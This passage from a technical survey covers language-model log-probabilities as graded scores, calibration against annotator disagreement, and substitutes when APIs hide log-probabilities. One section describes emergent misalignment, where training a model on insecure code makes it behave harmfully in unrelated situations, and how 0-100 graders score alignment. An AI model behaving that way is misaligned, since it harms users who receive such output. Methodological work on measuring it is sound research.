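A tie between modes counts as half a correct answer. GPT-4o's modes tied on 17% of the pairs, and on those pairs the mean chose the better response 72% of the time. That 22-point gain over the 50% credited for a tie adds 3.7 points to overall accuracy, out of the mean's total advantage of 4.0 points over the mode. For Llama, the same calculation accounts for 6.7 of 7.1 points. The mean is therefore hardly any better than the mode when the modes differ.

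Using a finer scale to break ties didn't help the mode much. On a scale from 1 to 99, GPT-4o's modes tied slightly more often, in 20% of pairs, and their accuracy fell to 81.7%. The mean's accuracy fell to 86.7% for GPT-4o and stayed at 79.3% for Llama. Taking the mean on a short scale therefore seems better.

The mean's advantage also appears outside the grading of chatbots. In *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, Thelwall and Yang (2025) had GPT-4o-mini rate 96,800 journal articles from one to four stars. UK universities had submitted the articles to a national assessment that destroyed the individual scores, so Thelwall and Yang used each department's average score as a stand-in. The probability-weighted mean of the model's ratings correlated better with these department averages than the most probable rating did. It was the best of five methods in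 24 of 34 fields, and those 24 contained 98% of the articles, but it was best in only three of the ten arts and humanities fields. *Judging It, Washing It* (2025) similarly found that weighted ratings of climate disclosures better separated companies on a list of top performers from the rest.

Some fractional differences are tiny. In one of Thelwall and Yang's examples, the log-probabilities were −0.003 for three stars, −5.75 for two and −9.88 for four, which gives a mean of 2.997. For another article, five runs of the same prompt gave means between 3.08 and 3.18. A small difference between two articles may therefore be noise, and averaging a few runs makes the ranking more reliable.

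### Training on the expected rating

Ordinary fine-tuning ignores the order of the ratings because, as *REAL* (2026) points out, its loss treats all wrong numbers alike. Suppose the correct rating is 4 and two models both give it a probability of 0.6. The first model puts the remaining 0.4 on a rating of 3, and the second puts it on a rating of 1. Both have a log loss of 0.51, but their mean ratings are 3.6 and 2.8, so their squared errors are 0.16 and 1.44. *TRACT* (2025) gives this mismatch between log loss and squared error as a reason the mean rating of an ordinarily fine-tuned model can still have a high error.

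Regression-aware fine-tuning adds the squared error of the mean to the training loss. For a model that answers without reasoning, the loss for a text with the correct rating *y* is

$$(\mu - y)^2 - \lambda \log P(y)$$

where *λ* sets the weight of the ordinary loss. The squared term alone would be a poor way to train confidence. A model that gave 3 and 5 a probability of 0.5 each would have no squared error when the answer was 4, just like a model that was certain of 4. Only the ordinary term penalises the unnecessary spread, so a user who wants to read the variance as uncertainty should test it after such training.

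### Confidence that takes distance into account

A user may still want a single confidence score for the chosen rating. Bodhwani, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *A Calibrated Reflection Approach for Enhancing Confidence Estimation in LLMs*, propose one that gives partial credit to nearby ratings. If *E* is the chosen rating and *C*ᵢ is the model's confidence in rating *i*, the adjusted confidence is

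$$\frac{\sum_i C_i \,/\, (1 + |i - E|)}{\sum_i C_i}$$

The paper also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A rating one step away counts for half, and a rating four steps away counts for a fifth. The two reviews at the start, which both had a top label probability of 0.6, get scores of 0.80 and 0.68. The running example also gets 0.80.

Bodhwani and colleagues used probabilities that the model wrote out for each label, not token probabilities. On a private set of 314 conversations, with a prompt that asked the model to reconsider its first judgement, the adjustment lowered ECE from 0.301 to 0.175 and raised AUROC from 0.697 to 0.740. But ECE was even lower, at 0.169, with neither that request nor the adjustment. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of distance from the effect of dividing by the total, which matters because probabilities written separately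 for each label need not sum to one.

Renormalised label probabilities already sum to one, so the formula can only raise the score of the chosen rating. That would make an overconfident model look worse if the score is judged by whether the exact rating is correct. The adjusted score is better understood as an average closeness to the chosen rating. A simpler alternative is the total probability within one point of the chosen rating, which is 1.0 for the first review and 0.6 for the second. Anyone with labelled texts can check this total by counting how often the reference rating is within one point of the chosen one.

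### Expected activations of neurons

Researchers have used the mean of a rating distribution to test explanations of what happens inside a language model. Each neuron produces a number, its activation, at every token of a text. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a short explanation of each neuron in GPT-2. They then tested the explanation by having a model predict the neuron's activations from it, a step called simulation.

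The simulator's input is the explanation and a text in which each token is paired with the word "unknown" instead of its activation. At each "unknown", the program takes the simulator's probabilities for the next token, keeps those for the whole numbers from 0 to 10, renormalises them and uses them to calculate the mean, which is the expected activation. The simulator processes the whole text in one run without generating anything, and no prediction influences a later one. The explanation's score is the Pearson correlation between the expected and real activations, which measures how closely the two follow a straight line.

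The mean is especially useful here because most activations are zero. Suppose the simulator assigns a probability of 0.99 to 0 at one token and 0.90 at another, and the remaining probability to 5. The mode is 0 at both tokens, but the means are 0.05 and 0.50. If the neuron really is more active at the second token, only the means reflect the difference. Halving every prediction would not change the score, because correlation ignores scale.

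GPT-2 has 307,200 neurons, and OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that just over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8. A low score can result from a poor explanation or a poor simulator, so the remaining neurons may still have simple explanations.

Later tests have kept the scale but obtained the numbers in other ways. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) uses a service that returns the expected level directly and accepts at most ten levels, so the scale runs from 0 to 9. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) asks Gemini Flash to write a number for each text, with decimals allowed. This method works without log-probabilities but doesn't show how the model spread its probability across the possible ratings.

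### Graders that score from 0 to 100

Safety researchers use a longer scale to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a common procedure in which GPT-4o scores each response from 0 to 100, once for alignment and once for coherence. Low alignment scores mean harmful or unethical content. Each final score is the average of the number tokens, weighted by their probabilities. If 30 has a probability of 0.6 and 40 has 0.4, the score is 34.

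The paper's formula multiplies each number by its probability and adds the results, which gives a mean only if the probabilities of the numbers sum to one. Suppose 30 has a probability of 0.30, 40 has 0.20, and words have the rest. The formula gives 17, but dividing by the label mass of 0.50 gives a mean of 34. Without the division, any probability the grader puts on words would lower the score and look like evidence of misalignment.

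Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, also take a weighted average, but their program returns no score if the number tokens have a total probability below 0.25. This filters out refusals and badly formatted replies. It is still a lenient cut-off, because up to three quarters of the probability can lie elsewhere. Let *m* be the label mass of the returned numbers and *μ*ᵣ their mean. If the rest of the probability could belong to any other numbers on the scale, the true mean lies between

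$$m\mu_r \quad\text{and}\quad m\mu_r + 100(1 - m)$$

If the returned numbers have a mean of 34, the mean over the full scale can lie anywhere from 8.5 to 83.5 when their total probability, *m*, is 0.25, and from 30.6 to 40.6 when *m* is 0.90. The ends of these ranges are worst cases, but some numbers may well be missing when a service returns 20 tokens and the scale has 101 values. In tests by Wang and colleagues on a scale from 1 to 99, the total probability of the returned numbers averaged about 0.9 when GPT-4o answered without reasoning and more than 0.99 when it reasoned first.

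A coarser scale avoids much of this problem. In *RELISH* (2026), a comparison method for rating translations from 0 to 100 uses only the 11 multiples of ten. The coarser scale also reduces ambiguity when a tokenizer splits numbers into digits, because "3" can begin only 30.

Many studies then turn the means into yes-or-no decisions. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) counts a response as emergent misalignment if its alignment score is below 30, its coherence score is above 50 and its subject is outside the training data. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), results in this field are sensitive to the choice of grader and thresholds. Reporting results at several thresholds would show how much a conclusion depends on the threshold chosen.

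### Round numbers, double peaks and uneven steps

On long scales, models give round numbers more probability. When GPT-4o rated responses from 1 to 99 after reasoning, Wang and colleagues found that multiples of five had an average probability of 0.036 each, compared with 0.002 for the numbers next to them. The 19 multiples of five therefore had about two thirds of the total probability. This makes the top label probability and the entropy hard to interpret, since they partly measure rounding. Rounding affects the mean less. If a model splits a score of 78 between 75 and 80, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, the mean is still 78.

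The mean rating can be misleading when the distribution has two separate peaks. Suppose a grader gives an answer a score of 10 with probability 0.6 and 90 with probability 0.4. The mean is 42, a score the grader would almost never give. The answer therefore passes a threshold of 30, even though the grader would usually score it far below that. When a decision depends on a threshold, the total probability below the threshold, here 0.6, is a better guide than the mean. If the standard deviation is large, the whole distribution is worth checking.

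Double peaks seem to be uncommon on short scales. Wang and colleagues measured how much probability they would have to add to give a distribution a single peak, as a share of the new total. For probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, adding 0.1 to the middle removes the dip, so the measure is 0.1 / 1.1 = 0.09. For GPT-4o without reasoning on RewardBench, the measure averaged 0.008 with a nine-point scale and 0.409 with a 99-point scale. Wang and colleagues attribute the high value largely to the model's tendency to give certain numbers, so it mostly doesn't reflect two competing opinions.

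The assumption of equal steps between ratings is harder to check. Suppose one text has a probability of 1 for a rating of 4, while another has a probability of 0.6 for 3 and 0.4 for 5. Their means are 4.0 and 3.8. If the step from 4 ("good") to 5 ("great") is twice as large as the others, the top rating should count as 6, which raises the second mean to 4.2 and reverses the order. The median ratings remain 4 and 3 whatever the spacing, because the median depends only on the order of the ratings.

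Models may also use a scale differently from people. Thelwall and Yang found that GPT-4o-mini's scores had a narrower range and a different average from those of the expert assessors, and they warn that the relation between the two scales may not be linear. They therefore compared rankings instead of scores. If a model gives one text a mean of 3.7 and another a mean of 3.2, this can be good evidence that the first is better, even if human raters would give them averages of 3.1 and 2.2.

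## Does the score track agreement among human annotators?

Calibrating a score to the majority label can conflict with calibrating it to the vote distribution. In the earlier example of a comment that 60% of annotators call hateful, the score would have to be 1.00 to match the majority label but 0.60 to match the votes.

Chat models' label probabilities tend to be much closer to 1.00 than annotators' vote shares are. The few studies that compare token probabilities with human votes or survey answers find a poor match. Probabilities that models write out as text match somewhat better, but still follow human disagreement only loosely.

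### Calibration to the majority or to the votes

Baan and colleagues argue that a classifier should count as perfectly calibrated if its probabilities match the distribution of annotators' votes. But if calibration is measured against the majority label, such a classifier has an error equal to one minus that label's average share of the votes. Their "oracle", which reproduces the votes in this way, has an error of 0.25 on ChaosNLI only because the majority label received 75% of the votes on average.

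They propose three other measures. Let *v*(*ℓ*) be the share of annotators who chose label *ℓ*. The first measure is the total variation distance, which is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{\ell \in L} \bigl|\hat{p}(\ell) - v(\ell)\bigr|$$

The second is the entropy of the model's distribution minus the entropy of the votes. The third is the share of texts on which the model ranks the labels in the same order as the votes do. Baan and colleagues used these measures to test an earlier claim that ECE can stand in for distance from the votes. They applied a temperature to a fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier, with these results:

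| Measure | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with temperature | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE against the majority | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Average total variation | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Average entropy difference, ignoring sign | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Same ranking of labels | 62% | 62% | 100% |

Temperature scaling reduced the ECE by nearly four fifths but reduced the distance from the annotators' votes by only about a sixth. It made very large errors rarer, but the model also matched the votes almost exactly on fewer texts.

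Total variation has a weakness of its own when each text has few votes. Baan and colleagues call it a proper scoring rule, meaning that honest probabilities get the best expected result. This holds if the evaluator knows the exact vote shares. With one vote per text, though, a score of 0.60 for the comment above has an expected distance of 0.48, while a score of 1.00 has 0.40, so the measure rewards false certainty. Squared distance avoids this. If *v* is the true share and *v*ₙ the share among *n* annotators, then

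$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{p} - v_n)^2\right] = (\hat{p} - v)^2 + \frac{v(1-v)}{n}$$

The last term doesn't depend on the model, so the best score is always the true share.

Calibration can account for disagreement if the reference is the label of one randomly chosen annotator instead of the majority label. An oracle that scores each label by the share of annotators who chose it then has no calibration error, because a label it scores 0.60 matches the reference 60% of the time. This is a weaker test than comparing the model's distribution with the annotators' on each text. If half the texts split 60 to 40 and half split 90 to 10, a model that gives every majority label 0.75 also passes, because those labels match the reference 75% of the time overall.

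### Is one distribution enough?

Two years later, the same four researchers took a more conciliatory position in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024). They accept that users need both warnings about likely errors and information about human opinion, but they object to using one distribution for both. If a model gives two labels 0.50 each, people may be evenly split, or the model may be unable to predict their answers. The researchers would keep the label distribution for human opinion and estimate the chance of error separately, for example with a second model trained to predict mistakes.

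*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) also treats the two as separate abilities and gives its own 60–40 example.

The right standard also depends on what the annotators were asked to do. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* draws on a distinction between guidelines that encourage different views and guidelines that prescribe one. If a platform has a detailed written policy on hate speech, a split vote may mean that some annotators misapplied it, so it makes sense to calibrate to the correct label. A researcher who wants to know how the public sees a comment, however, needs to measure the split itself.

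The distribution of annotators' votes is only an estimate. It can include careless answers and average over groups that disagree with each other. A 50–50 split could come from annotators who were all unsure, or from two equal-sized groups that each unanimously chose a different label.

### Distance and correlation

Many studies measure distance from the votes with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). It compares each distribution with their average, *m*, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which is the expected log-ratio between two distributions:

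$$\mathrm{JSD}(\hat{p}, v) = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat{p} \,\|\, m) + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(v \,\|\, m), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(a \,\|\, m) = \sum_{\ell} a(\ell) \log_2 \frac{a(\ell)}{m(\ell)}$$

With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no label in common. Some papers report its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, and also abbreviate it JSD. A divergence of 0.24 is a distance of 0.49, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

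To test whether a model distinguishes disputed texts from clear ones, researchers correlate the entropy of its distribution with the entropy of the annotators' votes over many texts. A small distance between the distribution and the votes doesn't show this. Researchers usually use Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both entropies rank the texts in the same order.

These measures can disagree about the same score. For the comment with a 60–40 vote, they give:

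| Score for "hateful" | Gap from the majority standard | Total variation | JSD | Entropy difference (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.24 | −0.97 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0 |

The model in the last row picks the minority label with a confidence of 0.60. It still has a lower JSD than the model that is certain of the majority label, and its entropy exactly matches that of the annotators' labels. Accuracy should therefore be reported alongside any of these measures.

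Small panels add noise. If 60% of a population would call a comment hateful, three randomly chosen annotators will be unanimous 28% of the time. Even if a model predicted the true share, the average JSD between its prediction and the panel's votes would be 0.09, so zero is not a realistic target.

### Token probabilities are sharper than votes

*Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?* (Lee, An and Thorne, 2023) is the most direct test of label log-probabilities. It uses ChaosNLI, which has 100 votes per item. In two of its three parts, annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they choose the more plausible of two explanations. Lee, An and Thorne numbered the options, shuffled them, took the model's five most probable tokens and renormalised the probabilities of those that stood for an option.

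A late version of GPT-3, text-davinci-003, had an entropy below 0.1 on most items. The entropy of the human votes was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 on items with two options, and between 0.8 and 1.0 on items with three. On the SNLI part, GPT-3's average total variation from the votes was 0.374, much worse than the fine-tuned RoBERTa's 0.26.

Stable Vicuna, a weaker chat model with 13 billion parameters, had the opposite problem, because it was uncertain about nearly everything:

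| Items | GPT-3, accuracy | GPT-3, total variation | Stable Vicuna, accuracy | Stable Vicuna, total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two explanations | 76.5% | 0.249 | 55.6% | 0.368 |
| Sentence pairs, SNLI | 62.7% | 0.374 | 34.2% | 0.451 |
| Sentence pairs, MNLI | 63.3% | 0.402 | 45.4% | 0.342 |
| 100 most disputed items | 50.0% | 0.494 | 42.7% | 0.240 |

On the most disputed items, Stable Vicuna came closer to the annotators' votes than any other model in the study. Lee and colleagues attribute this to coincidence, which seems right, since any model that always spreads its probability widely will come close to the votes on texts that divide annotators.

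Lee and colleagues also compared model entropy with human entropy on 318 items that other researchers had sorted by why annotators disagreed. They found no correlation for any of the reasons. The models are old, but this result bears most directly on whether scores track human agreement. It suggests that the scores were poorly ordered as well as too high.

Opinion surveys show the same sharpness. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked models to answer as members of a group, such as Democrats or the people of a particular country. The questions covered politics, values and interest in notable books from the past two decades. The researchers compared the token probabilities of the options with the group's real answers. They also had the models write a sequence of 30 simulated answers, or state the percentages directly.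 The average total variation from the real answers was:

| Model | Token probabilities | Token probabilities with temperature | 30 written answers | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.273 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.455 | 0.296 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.469 | 0.328 | 0.244 |

Giving every option the same probability would have scored 0.363, better than the token probabilities of any of the three models. Meister and colleagues attribute this partly to models putting nearly all the probability on one or two options. They note that Durmus and colleagues had found the same concentration, especially in models trained with human feedback, in an earlier comparison with surveys from many countries.

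Temperature scaling halved GPT-4's error, so its probabilities contained a good deal of information about the real answers but were too extreme. It barely helped Llama, whose errors must have had a different main cause.

Ignorance of public opinion can't fully explain the sharpness either. Meister and colleagues told a model the exact probability that a biased coin would land heads and asked it to simulate one flip. The token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the odds it had been given. The model came much closer when it wrote out 30 flips or stated the probability.

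Surveys are an imperfect guide to text classification because the model has no text to interpret and is playing a role. The averages also measure only distance, so they don't show whether the models were less certain about the questions that divided people most.

Badhe and colleagues provide the one comparable result for ordinary text labels. They used Civil Comments, which gives each online comment a toxicity score that reflects how many annotators found it toxic, and looked at comments with scores between 0.3 and 0.7, on which annotators were clearly divided. The model's renormalised label probabilities clustered above 0.90. Neither label's vote share exceeds 0.70 for these comments, so a probability above 0.90 is more than 0.20 too high whichever label the model chose. Badhe and colleagues report that Semantic Softmax, their method of counting synonyms, brought the scores close to the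 human average.

This is weak evidence for a general rule. It comes from a chart of one subset, the chart leaves out the comments on which people agreed, and the two models tested were small and not very accurate. But it fits the other results. A label probability of 0.98 from a chat model does not mean that 98% of people would choose that label.

### Stated probabilities

The larger and more recent studies mostly use other kinds of score, so their results apply to log-probabilities only by analogy. Wang and Li had three models write out a probability for each category, using two datasets with several annotators' votes per text. BABE has 3,575 news sentences, each labelled by five experts as factual, mixed or opinion. Measuring Hate Speech has 2,235 comments with at least two votes each. The table gives the average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the votes, first for the stated probabilities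 and then for the top label treated as certain.

| Model | BABE, probabilities | BABE, top label | Hate speech, probabilities | Hate speech, top label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.157 | 0.294 | 0.268 | 0.293 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.130 | 0.259 | 0.178 | 0.232 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.162 | 0.303 | 0.280 | 0.332 |

The probabilities were closer to the annotators' votes in all six comparisons. On hate speech, they helped least for Luna, the model with the most extreme values. Luna gave its top label a probability of at least 0.95 on 88% of the comments, while Sonnet 5 did so on 6%. Divergence fell by 9% for Luna and 23% for Sonnet 5.

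Beating a certain label is a low bar, however. Giving the top label a fixed 0.80 would cut the JSD for a 60–40 comment from 0.24 to 0.03 without using any information about how disputed that comment was. (It would add 0.11 for a unanimous one.)

Wang and Li's other analysis is more convincing because a fixed score could not produce its result. They compared sentences that a model had given the same top label and checked whether more experts had chosen that label when the model gave it a higher probability. For sentences labelled factual or opinion, expert agreement with the label generally rose with its probability for all three models. For sentences labelled mixed, there was no clear trend. The "mixed" label may be harder to interpret because a model can assign it either when a sentence combines fact and opinion or when the model is uncertain which of the two it is.

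They also grouped texts by how concentrated the probabilities were, measured as one minus normalised entropy, and calculated annotator agreement in each group. On BABE, agreement rose with concentration for Luna and Sonnet 5, but less regularly for Qwen. On hate speech, the most concentrated group had the highest agreement for every model, but the groups in between showed no consistent pattern. Very high concentration was therefore a better sign of consensus than moderate concentration was of mild disagreement.

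Wang and Li asked models for the probability that each category was appropriate. Ni and colleagues instead asked directly what proportion of annotators would choose a label. They tested models with 8 to 671 billion parameters on hate speech, three emotion tasks and preferences between chatbot answers. For each model, they correlated the variance implied by its predicted proportion *p*, which is *p*(1 − *p*), with the variance of the annotators' votes. Without examples in the prompt, the average correlations were modest, ranging from 0.10 for ambiguous emotions to 0.37 for hate speech.

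The type of training also mattered. Ni and colleagues paired ordinary chat models with DeepSeek-R1 models, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On texts that strongly divided annotators, the R1 models came closer to the annotators' votes than the chat models did in only 18% of 50 comparisons. Asking the chat models to reason step by step brought them closer in 70% of comparisons, so reasoning itself was probably not the cause. Ni and colleagues suspect that training on problems with a single right answer makes models worse at representing several defensible answers.

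None of these methods did well on the divisive texts in absolute terms. Each type of model had an average error of at least 0.19 on every task. A constant forecast of 0.50 would never have been off by more than 0.17, because the minority label on these texts had between a third and a half of the votes. However, a constant forecast could not identify which texts are divisive.

Stated percentages have since become common in survey research. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) uses them instead of log-probabilities because Meister and colleagues had reported that log-probabilities were poorly calibrated and because some services don't return log-probabilities. On 144 questions from the World Values Survey, GPT-5 had the highest average alignment with 66 countries and regions, at 0.86 out of 1. The alignment measure takes the order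 of the options into account, which makes high scores easier to reach. If people split 10–40–40–10 over four ordered options, an even guess of 25% each would score 0.90.

### Sampled labels

Sampled frequencies are closer to log-probabilities than stated percentages are, because they match the token probabilities when the model gives the label immediately at temperature 1. Lee and colleagues tested token probabilities and sampling on 300 ChaosNLI items. For GPT-3, the two methods were almost equally far from the annotators' votes, with distances of 0.330 for token probabilities and 0.334 for samples.

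*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sampled four recent models on each of 2,000 Reddit comments from GoEmotions, ten times at each of four temperatures. It compared the results with the votes of three to five annotators over 28 labels. It also tested a RoBERTa classifier fine-tuned on the dataset, using the classifier's output probabilities directly.

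| Model | JSD from the votes | Correlation of entropies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.228 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.204 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.219 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.235 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 0.299 | 0.471 |

The correlations for the four language models are positive but weak. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 brought every model closer to the votes, but at temperature 1 all four correlations were still about 0.21. A higher temperature spreads out the models' answers on every comment, whether or not people disagree about it.

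The small classifier's advantage suggests that the text contains the relevant information and that a model can learn it from human labels. Ni and colleagues also found that small fine-tuned models beat the best large models on most of their tests. An exception was preferences between chatbot answers, where the fine-tuned models' correlation with human variance was close to zero on a random sample.

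Ni and colleagues also compared sampling with stated percentages in 120 pairs of settings. The stated percentages tracked the variance of the votes better in 95% of the pairs, while sampling usually predicted the majority label better. Some of this difference is expected because the sampling prompts asked for the most likely human label, and a model that followed that instruction perfectly would give the majority label every time, however narrow the majority.

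### Why uncertainty and disagreement come apart

Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which is in the thing being predicted, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the predictor's lack of knowledge. When the task is to predict an annotator's label, disagreement among annotators is aleatoric, because giving the predictor more information about the text would not remove it.

Suppose a model has to predict the label of one random annotator and doesn't know the true share *v* who would say "hateful". Its best score, *p*, is the average of the values that *v* might have. The variance of the prediction then splits into two parts:

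$$p(1-p) = \mathbb{E}[v(1-v)] + \mathrm{Var}(v)$$

The first part is the expected disagreement among annotators, and the second is the model's uncertainty about what share of them would call the comment hateful. If the model is certain that annotators would split evenly, *p* is 0.50 and all the variance comes from disagreement. If a comment contains slang the model can't interpret, it may assign equal probability to everyone calling the comment hateful and to nobody doing so. Then *p* is also 0.50, but all the variance comes from the model's uncertainty. No calculation on the label probabilities alone can separate the two cases.

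Whether the score reflects either part depends on how the model was trained. As explained earlier, cross-entropy training on individual annotators' labels pushes the score towards the share of annotators who chose the label, while rewards for giving the majority label push it towards 1. If the training data contain only majority labels, cross-entropy training pushes the score towards the probability that the majority chose that label, which can be near 1 even when annotators split 60–40. This may be why chat models' scores can fail to reflect disagreement that the same models report when asked.

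Model uncertainty and human disagreement should still rise together when they share a cause, most obviously ambiguity. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), 13 language models and three doctoral students labeled texts from 14 political science studies under the same instructions. The models disagreed with each other more on texts where the students also disagreed. Clarifying a vague codebook increased agreement among people and between people and models, which supports the idea that unclear texts and rules caused both kinds of disagreement. The study compared single labels from different models, so it doesn't show that one model's probabilities would have identified the same texts.

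The score tracks human agreement less closely when people see something that the model misses. In the emotion study, the models' label frequencies followed the human ones fairly well for gratitude and love, which people often express explicitly, but poorly for approval and realization, which depend more on context. Inoshita and colleagues found that they could partly predict how well the models would do from how close an emotion's name and vocabulary were to the texts.

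The score also tracks agreement less well when annotators disagree because of their values. Two people can understand an insult the same way but firmly disagree on whether it is hateful, and the wording may not lower the model's confidence. Ni and colleagues read the reasoning behind 40 conflicting predictions. In 85% of cases, the R1 model's reasoning relied on the assumption that everyone would apply the guidelines the same way, while the ordinary chat model's reasoning took people's different backgrounds into account.

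A user can test whether a score indicates consensus as Wang and Li did, by collecting several votes on each text in a sample and checking whether more annotators chose the top label when its score was higher, comparing only texts with the same top label. Five votes give a rough estimate of agreement on a single text, since the standard error of a 60% share is 0.22. Averaging over 50 texts with similar scores reduces the standard error to about 0.03, which is small enough to see whether a score of 0.99 goes with more agreement than a score of 0.80.

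## What can be used when a model does not return log-probabilities?

Many commercial models return log-probabilities only under certain settings, and some never return them. A user can instead ask the model to write its confidence, run it several times and count the labels, or switch to a decision endpoint. These substitutes estimate something slightly different from the label probability, and some lose the fine differences that make label probabilities useful for ranking.

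### Which models return log-probabilities

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as its most capable model, it offered neither log-probabilities nor a choice of temperature, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). For the GPT-6 family in general, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability settings from any request that uses reasoning. Access therefore depends on whether reasoning can be turned off:

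| Model | Can reasoning be turned off? | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | No | Never |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | No | Never |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Yes | Only with reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Sol | Yes | Only with reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Luna | Yes | Only with reasoning off |

GPT-6.1 Terra reasons by default, so the user has to turn reasoning off. Doing so loses little for simple labelling, because the label's probability after reasoning is often close to 1 and is a poor indicator of whether the label is right.

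Some users have reported missing log-probabilities even with settings that should have worked. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user tested four models. GPT-5.1 returned up to five tokens per position, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 gave a server error whenever the request asked for more than one. In a later test, a request for 20 tokens worked on GPT-5.4 but still failed on GPT-5.4 mini. One token is not enough to renormalise, because if the chosen label has a probability of 0.60 and the rest are hidden, its renormalised score could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.

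In another forum post, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user wanted log-probabilities as a confidence signal for classification. With reasoning off, GPT-5.1 returned nine log-probabilities for a free-form reply but none with structured outputs, which force the reply into a given JSON format. GPT-4.1 returned them in both cases. OpenAI may have since fixed these faults, and newer models may not have them. Asking for a bare label instead of JSON would avoid the fault with structured outputs, and format errors were rare when Cook and Song let recent models answer freely.

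Jiri_Podivin, in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, reported that Google's Gemini rejected the log-probability setting when called through an interface that imitates OpenAI's. A reply on Google's forum confirmed that this interface did not support it yet. In 2025, Google's own Gemini interface did have settings for requesting log-probabilities, while Anthropic's interface had none. Support varies between models and even between interfaces to the same model, so the quickest check is a test request for as many tokens as the label set needs, in the output format the user plans to use.

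Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read the logit of every token in the vocabulary, so no label is missing. They can also choose the position to read and score labels that the model did not write. A company that hosts the same model may still hide these values, as DeepSeek did by returning placeholders of −9999.

An open model can provide a confidence score for a closed model's label. The user takes the label from the closed model and reads the probability that the open model gives to that label. Because the score and the label come from different models, the score needs testing on labelled texts, but it may still identify difficult texts.

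### Confidence written as text

Stated confidence is the substitute that takes the least compute. The model is prompted for a label and a probability, and it gives both in one reply. This works with any model, including one that reasons before answering.

A confidence score that the model writes out is ordinary generated text. Hume (2026) points out in *Jev's Architecture Unmasked* that a model's probability of writing "90% confident" does not establish a 90% chance of being right. The written score can also differ from the label's token probability. For example, a model can give a label a probability of 0.999 and then write that it is 80% sure.

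For chat models, stated confidence can be more useful than label probabilities, since training often pushes those probabilities much too close to 1. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues tested ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude on three sets of questions. Stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the models' own probabilities, often with about half the ECE. A comparison from May 2026 found a smaller difference. The ECE of stated confidence was close to that of token probabilities and often slightly lower.

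Stated probabilities can also make it hard to rank texts, which is a separate problem from calibration. Models tend to write a few round numbers, such as 90% and 95%, so many texts tie. In Wang and Li's study, for example, most of GPT-5.6 Luna's stated probabilities for hate speech were close to 1.

Suppose a model labels 100 texts and writes only two confidence values:

| Stated confidence | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Accuracy |
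|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 8 | 88% |
| 90% | 20 | 12 | 63% |

The ECE is 0.13. The AUROC is 0.675, but a third of that comes from ties, which count half. A reviewer with time for only ten texts can't use the score to choose among the 32 texts at 90%. Ten chosen at random from that group would contain 3.75 errors on average, compared with 2 in ten chosen at random from all the texts. Token probabilities rarely tie at full precision. Qwen3-4B's scores on BoolQ still ranked answers well when they differed only after many nines, and no model is likely to write out that many.

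Researchers at Amazon reduced the ties by weighting each digit the model could have written by its token probability. This is the mean-rating method applied to confidence. Suppose the model states its confidence from 0 to 9 and writes "9" for two texts:

| Digit | Probability, first text | Probability, second text |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Weighted confidence | 8.95 | 8.10 |

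The second text now ranks lower although the written digit is the same. The method raised the area under the accuracy-rejection curve by 2.3 points. The curve shows the accuracy of the remaining answers as the user rejects more of the least confident ones, so the area is roughly the average accuracy over all rejection rates.

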